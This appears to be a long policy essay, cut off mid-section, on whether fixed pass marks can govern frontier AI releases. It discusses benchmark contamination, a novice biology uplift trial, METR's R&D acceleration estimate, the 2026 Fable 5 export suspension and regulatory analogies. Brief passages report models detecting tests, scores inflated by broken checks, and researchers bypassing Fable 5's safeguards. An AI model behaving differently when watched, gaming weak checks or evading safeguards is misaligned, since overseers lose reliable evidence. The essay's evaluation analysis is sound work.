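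OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have earned at least ten percentage points on broken tasks. This is possible because some checks accepted incomplete solutions.

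OpenAI writes that such results inform its decisions on safety and deployment. A developer that had tied a release condition to either test would have had to replace the test within months, after learning which models failed. Both tests had been heavily used and scrutinized. A confidential test of dangerous abilities is less likely to leak into training data, but fewer people can look for its faults.

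A model usually scores higher on a test if it has already seen the questions. On a test of coding ability, the higher score exaggerates what the model can do, so a threshold based on that score would take effect too early. On a test of refusals, it makes the model look safer than it is. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test even weaker evidence of safety.

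### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biological weapons are the hardest case for establishing whether a test measures the harm people fear, because nobody can run a real attack as an experiment. The best available substitute is a randomised trial with harmless materials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial so far.

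The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI models. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, without instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI. The researchers had registered completion of the three core tasks in advance as their main measure of success.

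Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The people with AI did better on four of the five separate tasks and at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. They did better most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

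Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. According to the model, the true value has a 95% chance of being in that range. The earlier interval has the same upper limit by coincidence, but it is for completing the core sequence.

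Suppose a capability threshold required stronger safeguards for any model that doubled novices' chance of success. Both intervals contain 2, so neither could show that the models were below the threshold. Both also contain 1, the value for no effect. If 66 of every 1,000 novices succeeded without AI, the main result would be compatible with between about 16 and 172 succeeding with it. As with the invented trial of 40 novices in each group, the lack of a significant difference isn't enough to pass the models. The pooled analysis gave an 85.5% probability that they helped.

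The trial was too small for the question because the tasks proved harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they actually saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The size needed to clear a harmless model can be estimated from the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio, which for two groups of n people with the same success rate p is about

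√(2(1 − p)/(np)).

With p at 6.6%, a trial of a model that gave no help would need about 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the model's ratio was below 2. That is six times the size of this trial. The participants would also need eight weeks in a laboratory, and the companies would probably have released better models by the time the researchers published. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't describe the worst that frontier models could do.

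Even a precise trial result would not fully measure the threat, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps separately instead of as one project. Tests on a screen are cheaper, but may measure something different from both the trial and the threat. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That result would have triggered a threshold of 2. The studies used different tasks and measures, so their results don't contradict each other, but a rule-writer's choice of test would largely have determined whether the threshold was met.

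### When the threshold falls inside the margin of error

Tests of automated AI research have the same difficulty. Anthropic's threshold, for example, is a doubling of the pace of progress. The most thorough outside attempt to measure something close to this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent eleven weeks at the company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate, based on Anthropic's own index, that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

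A threshold of 2 lies inside both ranges. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic's threshold also refers to the pace of 2018 to 2024, while METR's baseline begins in March 2024. In a post quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. She may be right, but someone who preferred another baseline could disagree without misreading the data.

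METR also warned that the index uses only easily verified tasks and may exaggerate real improvement. Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* give this worry some support. It estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Those rates look low compared with horizons of 11 hours or more on METR's test. The success rate also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for one kind of programming. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice.

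Part of the gap comes from definitions. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code and might finish the same work sooner. Whoever writes a condition meant to detect automated research would still have to choose between these measures, which could differ by a year or more of progress.

### What people can check now

Supporters of pass marks can answer that these failures all concern the most ambitious tests. A condition can also require simpler properties, some of which people can already check.

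| Property | Can people check it now? | What the condition has to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures, such as who can reach the model's weights | Yes, with records and staged attacks | The measures, and the attackers' time and budget |
| Response times, such as how soon staff pause a run after an alert | Yes, with logs and unannounced drills | When the clock starts, and what counts as a response |
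| Rate of a defined misbehaviour, such as cheating on set tasks | Yes, for those tasks | The instructions, tools, scoring and number of runs |
| Length of software task a model can complete | Only within the test's range | The treatment of cheating, the set-up and the version of the test |
| Help to novices with biological weapons | Not precisely enough | The increase that matters, and a trial large enough to detect it |
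| Acceleration of AI research | Not precisely enough | The baseline, the index and which unreleased models to include |

Pass marks for the first three would be practical to test. If staff responded in time in all of 59 unannounced drills, an inspector could be 95% confident that they do so at least 95% of the time. Three hundred runs without cheating would support, by the 3/n bound, a 1% limit on the rate of cheating on the same kind of task.

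These properties are weak evidence of how dangerous the model is. A company could guard its weights perfectly, answer every alert within minutes and still sell a model that helps people make a pathogen. Pass marks for these properties can rule out a badly protected release, but someone still has to judge how dangerous the model itself is.

A crude test for the dangers themselves may also be better than relying on a human judge. Suppose the test misses 20% of dangerous models, while a judge with all the evidence fails to recognise only 10%. If the judge then excuses a quarter of the dangerous models they recognise because a launch is close, they let through 10% + 0.25 × 90%, or 32.5%. The test lets through fewer dangerous models than the judge if the judge excuses more than one in nine of those they recognise.

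This argument is sound but incomplete, because it counts only the dangerous models that get through, and a rule can also hold back harmless ones. One cautious version would require safeguards unless the whole confidence interval lay below the threshold. This would give developers a reason to pay for larger trials, since a model could almost never pass on the basis of a small one. But in a trial the size of Hong and colleagues', a model that gave novices no help would fail about four times in five. That failure rate might be acceptable if failing meant adding a filter, but much less so if it meant cancelling the release.

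### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement can be tested by experiment. Several independent teams could test the same ten models from the same written instructions, without seeing one another's results. If the teams agreed on whether each model passed in nearly every case, the objection that testers reach different results would be much weaker. If they disagreed on three or four models, more careful wording would probably not be enough to make the pass mark defensible.

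For biology, researchers would need to test several models of different strength, both on screen and in laboratory trials large enough to detect the increase that matters. If the on-screen scores predicted success in the laboratory, developers could run the cheaper on-screen tests before each release and repeat the laboratory trials occasionally. A single trial can't establish this, because it gives only one point of comparison. New, secret questions would show how much training had inflated scores on the old ones.

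Comparing a crude rule with discretion would take longer. Developers or regulators could record whether a fixed rule would have allowed each release, alongside the actual decision, and compare both with what happened afterwards. Catastrophes are too rare for this, so the comparison would have to rely on lesser incidents, such as confirmed misuse or agents escaping their limits. It would also miss most of the harm a refused model might have done, since nobody outside the company would have used the model.

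## Do vague or shifting criteria delay approval?

When tests are unreliable, a release may have to wait. Developers often blame the wait on unclear rules, and sometimes they are right, but clearer rules shorten only some delays. Three causes are common:

- The system isn't ready. GPT-6.1 Astra is an example, and OpenAI acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow its releases. Rewording them would not have made the model ready.
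- The evidence is hard to get. A biology trial like that of Hong and colleagues takes weeks of laboratory work, and a well-worded pass mark doesn't make cells grow faster.
- Nobody knows what would count as enough. The developer has made its repairs and has its results, but no one can tell it whether they are sufficient, or the answer changes after it has done the work.

If officials have a standard but keep it secret, they need to publish it. If they keep changing it, they need a rule for changing it. Better wording can help only if they have never worked out a standard, and even then somebody has to work one out first.

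An argument over criteria can delay approval by much less time than the argument lasts. Suppose repairs take 10 days, tests take 12 and agreeing on a standard takes 15. If all three happen at the same time, the wait is 15 days, and a clear standard at the start would save only three. But a developer often can't choose the right repair or test until it knows the standard. If repairs and tests both start only once the standard is agreed, the wait is 27 days, and a clear standard would save all 15 days of argument.

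### The letter that suspended Fable 5

The closest AI case is the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has stronger safeguards. Anthropic released them on June 9 and received the Commerce Department's letter three days later.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. The letter cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the department's export regulations, lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security's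 *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that chip exporters have received such letters fairly regularly about particular customers in China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

It is doubtful whether either provision covers access to a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends a prompt and reads the reply never receives the model's weights or source code. Commerce had also told companies, in three advisory opinions still on its website, that remote access to cloud software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

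The letter demanded that Anthropic obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), it did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Freifeld reported for Reuters that it did name a danger, that the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both reports can be true, because the letter named a danger without explaining why these two models posed it.

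The immediate trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. Administration officials described a much worse problem. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the workaround opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. The government has not published evidence that would show which account is correct.

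The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. A senior official told Fox Business that the company didn't take a request for repairs seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take the model down within 90 minutes.

### Whether Anthropic could have known the criteria

No published criteria existed when the letter arrived. The June 2 executive order gave officials 60 days to develop their classified test and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", so neither was due until August. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order itself doesn't define the term.

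Officials may have stated their expectations privately. Anthropic says it worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and a person close to the company told Freifeld that the government had approved the release. Fox Business' sources say the government had made clear that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the new order. Even if all this is true, Anthropic could have known that officials would judge the model without knowing what result would make them withdraw it.

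Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent a letter on June 18 asking what evidence the department required, whether it had applied the same standard to other models, what criteria would end the restriction, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They requested an answer by June 26.

On that day, Commerce partly relented. It let listed organisations and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. Restricting access to a short list of known users is also a safeguard, so officials could have had a good reason, but they gave no general rule.

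### What ended the suspension

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days. Customers regained access on July 1, which is why some accounts count 19.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three Anthropic commitments mentioned in Lutnick's letter: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. None of these is a test result, and the specific terms remain undisclosed. The department may restore the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but the letter doesn't define criteria for doing so or promise notice, a hearing or an appeal.

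Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This praise covers the old safeguards too, so it doesn't show what the old ones lacked. There is also no evidence that officials had asked for a 99% block rate before they saw the result.

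The repair also didn't match the stated objection, because the letter was about who could use the models, while the new classifier changed what Fable 5 would do for anyone. When the controls ended, foreign nationals could use it again. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had met the department's concerns, particularly about foreign access. A developer with only the letter to go on might have spent those weeks building a system to check users' nationality. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) quoted Lutnick as saying in September that Anthropic had "done what we asked", but other developers still can't tell what he asked for.

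The delay probably had three causes, since Anthropic needed time to train the classifier, both sides needed time to examine Amazon's evidence, and neither had a public standard to apply. How much a clear standard would have helped depends on what it required. If the standard had counted only bypasses that gave users abilities other available models lacked, there would have been no suspension, assuming Anthropic's tests were right. If it had required developers to block every reported bypass, Fable 5 would still have stayed off until the classifier was ready. Anthropic hasn't said when that was, so outsiders can't calculate how many of the 18 days were due to vagueness.

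Distrust may have mattered too. Earlier that year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Published criteria would have made it easier to see whether this dispute affected the decision.

### Pre-release access under an unpublished framework

The government's main scheme, early access of up to 30 days under the June order, is nominally voluntary. But in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow this path (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the Fable letter and that it hadn't needed their review.

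Officials finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither clearly. Participating companies receive the details. Fortune (2026) found that other developers don't know the thresholds or which "trusted partners" get early access to the models. The order classifies the test but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government doesn't have to broadcast something just because it is unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

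Secrecy of this kind needn't delay the companies inside the scheme, which can ask officials what they want. It is harder on a small developer, which can't predict whether its next model will need a review and can't schedule one. A columnist at Semafor doubts that officials are hiding much and thinks they haven't worked out the criteria yet. If so, publishing the framework would show that the criteria are unfinished but wouldn't supply the missing ones.

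De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government can publish what triggers a review even if it needs to keep some of its tests secret. For decades, export rules stated the key lengths at which encryption products needed a licence, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She would combine a public trigger with a maximum review period and a short list of possible outcomes, each with written reasons.

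She also found that the order doesn't specify when the 30-day clock starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when time runs out. This mattered in June, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved customers at the government's request. The restriction lasted about two weeks. OpenAI accepted it as a short-term step but said that such reviews were not sustainable. De Mooy proposes letting the developer release the model when the period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and state their reasons. Experience with drug deadlines suggests that this default could also cause problems.

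### Nuclear plants under two licensing systems

Under the older American system for licensing nuclear plants, a utility first got a construction permit, often based on a preliminary design, and applied for a separate operating licence once it had largely built the plant. Regulators could tighten the requirements in between, and did after the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities then had to redesign and rebuild parts of unfinished plants.

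Builders completed the first reactor at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire in 1986, ten years after getting the construction permit. The reactor did not get a full-power licence until 1990, mainly because of a dispute over emergency planning. New rules after the Three Mile Island accident required evacuation plans for the surrounding area, which extended into Massachusetts, and Massachusetts refused to take part. This is a fairly clear case of a finished system being delayed by a requirement that was added after construction began.

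The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted an alternative in 1989, the combined licence. It authorises a company to build a reactor and, if the reactor passes the checks in the licence, to operate it. Each of these checks, called inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria, pairs a design commitment with a way of checking it and a result that counts as success. For example, a pump may have to deliver at least a stated flow in a test. The commission must find that the company has met all the acceptance criteria before the company loads fuel. An opponent who wants a hearing at that stage must show that the company has not met, or will not meet, a criterion and explain the consequences for safety.

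Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia were the first reactors to operate under this system. They got their licences in February 2012, and their owners expected them to start in 2016 and 2017. They entered commercial service in July 2023 and April 2024, and their cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. The final decision on Vogtle 3 took about a week. Its operator reported in late July 2022 that it had completed all 398 sets of checks, and the commission allowed it to load fuel on August 3. Inspectors had already been checking the work for years, and the operator didn't have to reargue what a safe plant was.

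The long delay came mostly from construction. Engineers hadn't finished the detailed design when work began, prefabricated sections arrived late or needed repairs, and the reactor's designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. Workers later had to redo some of the electrical cabling. No change in the acceptance criteria would have prevented these problems.

Vogtle 1, an older reactor built on the same site under the two-step system, took ten years and ten months from the start of construction to commercial service. Vogtle 3 took ten years and four months. A comparison of two reactors can't isolate the effect of a licensing system, especially since American companies had lost much of their experience of nuclear construction by 2013. But it doesn't support the idea that fixed criteria are enough to make a large project quick.

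Holding the builders to fixed criteria also caused some delay. In 2012, workers installed reinforcing steel for Vogtle 3's foundation that didn't match the licensed design, and they couldn't pour the concrete until the commission had approved an amendment. The two reactors needed well over a hundred licence amendments. The design had also changed before licensing. The commission first certified it in 2006, but in 2009 the commission began requiring new reactors to allow for the impact of a large aircraft, which led Westinghouse to redesign the building that shields the reactor.

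If a licence described an AI model in as much detail as a nuclear licence describes a reactor, the developer would need amendments far more often than a reactor operator does. A reactor design can stay much the same for ten years, but a developer may change a model's safeguards several times in a month. Criteria for AI would have to describe results, such as the share of attacks a safeguard stops, and leave the developer free to change how it achieves them.

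### Agreeing on a drug trial before it starts

Drug regulation has a procedure that settles less of the decision in advance. A company planning a large trial can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a special protocol assessment, which Congress put into law in 1997. The company submits the trial's design, including the patients it will enrol, the comparison treatment, the statistical analysis and the endpoint (the outcome the trial will measure). The FDA aims to respond within 45 days, and the two sides put any agreement in writing.

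After the trial begins, the agreement can change only if the company and the agency both consent in writing, or if the head of the reviewing division finds that a substantial scientific issue, essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness, has emerged since testing began. The division must explain the finding in writing and offer the company a meeting. The agreement doesn't guarantee approval, because the results may be poor or reveal side effects. It protects the company from running the agreed trial for years, succeeding, and then learning that the agency wanted a different trial.

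The FDA applied the exception to Amarin, a drug company. The two had agreed on a trial to test whether Amarin's fish-oil drug, Vascepa, lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, in patients already taking statins. The trial showed that it did. But while Amarin was developing the drug, large trials of other drugs that lower triglycerides failed to show the expected benefit for patients' hearts. In October 2013, the FDA withdrew the agreement because it no longer accepted lower triglycerides as good enough evidence of a lower risk of heart attacks.

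Amarin had to wait for a trial of more than 8,000 patients, which in 2018 reported a 25% reduction in serious cardiovascular events. Critics suspect that the mineral oil in the placebo harmed the comparison group and exaggerated the benefit. The FDA approved the wider use in December 2019, so the change of criterion delayed approval by about six years while the company gathered evidence on an outcome that matters to patients. If the FDA had been unable to reopen the agreement, it might have had to accept an endpoint that its scientists no longer trusted.

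A similar agreement could have settled in advance how much a model must help novices in a biology trial before it counts as dangerous, but it would not have shortened the trial. The FDA's grounds for reopening an agreement are much narrower than "should circumstances change" in Lutnick's letter.

### The effect of deadlines on decisions

Giving the judge a deadline can also reduce delay. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees, and the agency has aimed to decide most applications within set periods, now generally ten months for an ordinary review and six for a priority one.

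Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that the agency began making many of its decisions just before the deadline. They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a manufacturer would later withdraw the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high in the first group (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). The odds of a later boxed warning, the agency's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

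FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that their own analysis didn't support the finding. Carpenter and colleagues published a correction that July and stood by their main conclusion. Even before the correction, the intervals were so wide that the size of the effect was very uncertain. Another possible explanation is that reviewers may take longer over drugs that already worry them, so those drugs pile up near the deadline. In that case, the deadline wouldn't be making the decisions worse.

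*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Studies disagree about whether faster review in general is linked to harm. Olson's *The Risk We Bear* (2008) linked it to more serious side effects, while Grabowski and Wang's *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (2008) found no such link after allowing for other features of the drugs. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues calculated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost to unsafe drugs. Deadlines could therefore make some decisions worse and still benefit patients overall.

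That balance might not carry over to frontier AI, because a withdrawn drug stops harming new patients, while the worst harm from a model could be sudden and irreversible. A missed FDA deadline also doesn't put the drug on the market. De Mooy's proposal would put more pressure on officials, since one who ran out of time would have to invoke a legal power or let the release go ahead. One outcome she suggests could reduce this danger by letting officials order a fixed-length delay to obtain a particular piece of evidence, as long as they stated in writing what was missing.

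### Reasons to leave a criterion open

A 1938 American law let a company sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, the agency received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The agency's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the evidence of safety inadequate and asked for more, which kept the drug from going on sale automatically. The company complained about the delay. In November 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which by then had affected thousands of children.

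A precise list of safety criteria written in 1960 might have allowed thalidomide's approval, because companies didn't routinely test sedatives for harm to a fetus. Kelsey's concerns initially included poor data and later nerve damage, and an open-ended requirement to show safety let her keep asking for evidence. The delay protected people, although nobody could have proved this at the time. Precise conditions for deploying AI can likewise miss dangers that their writers haven't thought of. A fixed test can also turn out to be faulty, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench.

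Vague criteria sometimes serve someone's interests rather than reflect honest uncertainty. Someone who opposes a technology can demand "adequate" assurance and then reject every offer as inadequate, without arguing for a ban. Officials may want room to bargain, and vague criteria let them treat each company separately. Kessler told the House committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". Companies like latitude too, as the wording of their safety frameworks suggests. People who benefit from a vague criterion are unlikely to adopt a better one just because someone drafts it.

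Open-ended criteria do the least harm when the judge is competent, explains each request and is accountable to someone else. Kelsey told the applicant what was missing from its application. By contrast, Commerce's first letter gave Anthropic little to respond to.

### Records that would separate the causes

Researchers could learn much more from dated records than from complaints about delay. For each review, they would need the dates on which the developer submitted the model, officials requested evidence, the developer supplied it, either side changed the system or the criteria, and officials reached a decision. The explanations predict different patterns:

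| Explanation | Pattern in the records |
|---|---|
| The system wasn't ready | Approval follows a repair, and the repaired system does better on the same test |
| The evidence was hard to get | Most of the wait is time spent running tests that both sides had agreed on |
| The criteria were unclear | Officials ask for new kinds of evidence after getting what they requested, and similar models wait for very different periods |
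| Someone wanted delay or latitude | The criteria stay unclear after others offer workable wording, or officials apply them differently to similar companies |

A more direct test for vagueness could have several qualified officials judge the same file separately, using the same written criteria. If they often reached different verdicts, a developer would find it very hard to predict the outcome. If they agreed, unclear wording would be an unlikely cause of delay, though the officials might share an understanding that outsiders lack. Comparing waiting times before and after a criterion is published would also help, but there are only a few major releases a year, and the models would change in the meantime.

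Records of four things would resolve most of the open questions about the Fable 5 case: what officials told Anthropic before the launch, how CAISI assessed the Amazon report, when the new classifier was ready, and the full terms of Anthropic's commitments. For example, if the classifier was ready by June 20, repairs could not explain the last ten days of the suspension.

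## Do conflicts of interest change verdicts?

The missing records in the Fable 5 case might also show whether the US government's quarrel with Anthropic affected its decision. Like government officials, every other likely judge of an AI release would gain from one verdict or the other, and some have reasons to want either one.

| Possible judge | What it could gain | Verdict this favours |
|---|---|---|
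| The developer | Sales from a release, and faster research from internal use | Approval |
| An assessor that depends on the developer | The next contract, and continued access | Approval, or mild criticism |
| A government | Useful models for its own agencies, a lead over other states, leverage over a company | Either |
| A competitor | Customers who won't wait for a delayed model | Refusal |
| A safety organisation | Funding, influence and public attention | A finding of danger |

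A stake in the outcome gives a judge a reason to favor one verdict, but judges sometimes decide against their own interest. Developers have the most money at stake. Anthropic's new shareholders expect it to sell models, yet it announced its pause on general releases in the same month that it listed its shares.

Assessors have far less money and depend on fewer clients. Many are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that this puts them at risk of depending financially on the companies they assess. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post about New York's AI law, points out that a developer has considerable leverage over an assessor's findings when it pays the assessor and decides whether to hire it again. A developer that controls access can have similar leverage even over an unpaid assessor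 such as Transluce.

The US government had been Anthropic's customer, but it had blacklisted the company in a dispute over military uses by the time Commerce officials decided whether Fable 5 could stay on sale. A grudge would be a reason for a harsh verdict, but agencies that want the best models for themselves have a reason to be lenient, as does a president who wants to encourage superintelligence. The suspension and its end 18 days later are consistent with either motive or with neither.

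The report that prompted the suspension came from Amazon, which sells its own AI models and could have gained customers while Fable 5 was unavailable. Amazon was also one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it stood to lose money from the suspension. Nobody has shown that either interest influenced Amazon's researchers.

Safety organisations can benefit from the remedies they recommend. The heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and SaferAI signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter on embedded evaluators, and their organisations could get more work if companies met the letter's conditions. Their arguments may still be right, but readers should know about this interest before treating the signatures as disinterested.

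Conflicts of interest are harder to spot when they come from future jobs than from contracts. The Carnegie report on California's AI law, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, is unusually open about where its contributors went next. Besides the writer who went to Anthropic and the adviser who went to OpenAI, two of its thirteen writers have moved to Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Another works at Transluce, and the report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating AI. These jobs create incentives to favor different conclusions, and the footnotes can't show whether anyone had a new employer in mind while writing.

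A list of stakes therefore doesn't show that anyone's verdict was biased. To find out whether stakes affect verdicts, researchers need cases where the judge's stake changed but what was being judged stayed the same.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to change how industrial plants got their pollution auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

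Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit from a firm that the plant chose and paid. The rules for auditors were strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

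The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and randomly assigned the other 233 to a new one, which had four parts:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
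4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

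| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit (75 to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of particulate readings as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

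Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work under the two systems, they found about the same change in reporting. So the improvement came from the same firms reporting more truthfully under different incentives, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

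The share of readings within the legal limits rose by an estimated 2.7 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, presumably because the regulator seldom closed a plant or cut off its power for a small violation but often did so, or threatened to, when a reading exceeded ten times the limit. More truthful reports thus changed behaviour mainly where plants expected serious penalties. In AI, even a perfectly honest assessor might achieve less than the Gujarat auditors did, because nobody has to act on its findings.

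The experiment doesn't show how much depends on who pays the auditor, because the researchers introduced the first three parts together and had too few plants to test each one separately. The parts also support one another. An auditor can take a higher fee and still not measure anything if nobody repeats the readings. And if plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win work, even when some readings are repeated.

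There are only hints about the effects of individual parts of the reform. When the accuracy payments began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old one, but the researchers had not randomised the start of the payments. Audit firms that had recently had a reading repeated at an old-system plant also seemed to become more accurate at such plants, though the researchers call this result tentative. A legislature that only moved AI auditors' pay to a central fund therefore couldn't count on an 80% fall in false reports.

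Gujarat's old system also weakens the case for accreditation, which the post on New York's law calls the standard solution when developers choose their own assessors. Gujarat certified its auditors, renewed their certificates and limited how long they could serve a client, yet 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance. Accreditation can keep out unqualified assessors, but those who pass may still favor the client because they want to be rehired.

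### Issuer-paid credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for these ratings. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. The four-year gap let researchers use one agency's ratings as a benchmark for the other's. If S and M are the two agencies' ratings of the same bond, the effect of S&P's switch is roughly

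(S − M) after 1974 − (S − M) before 1974.

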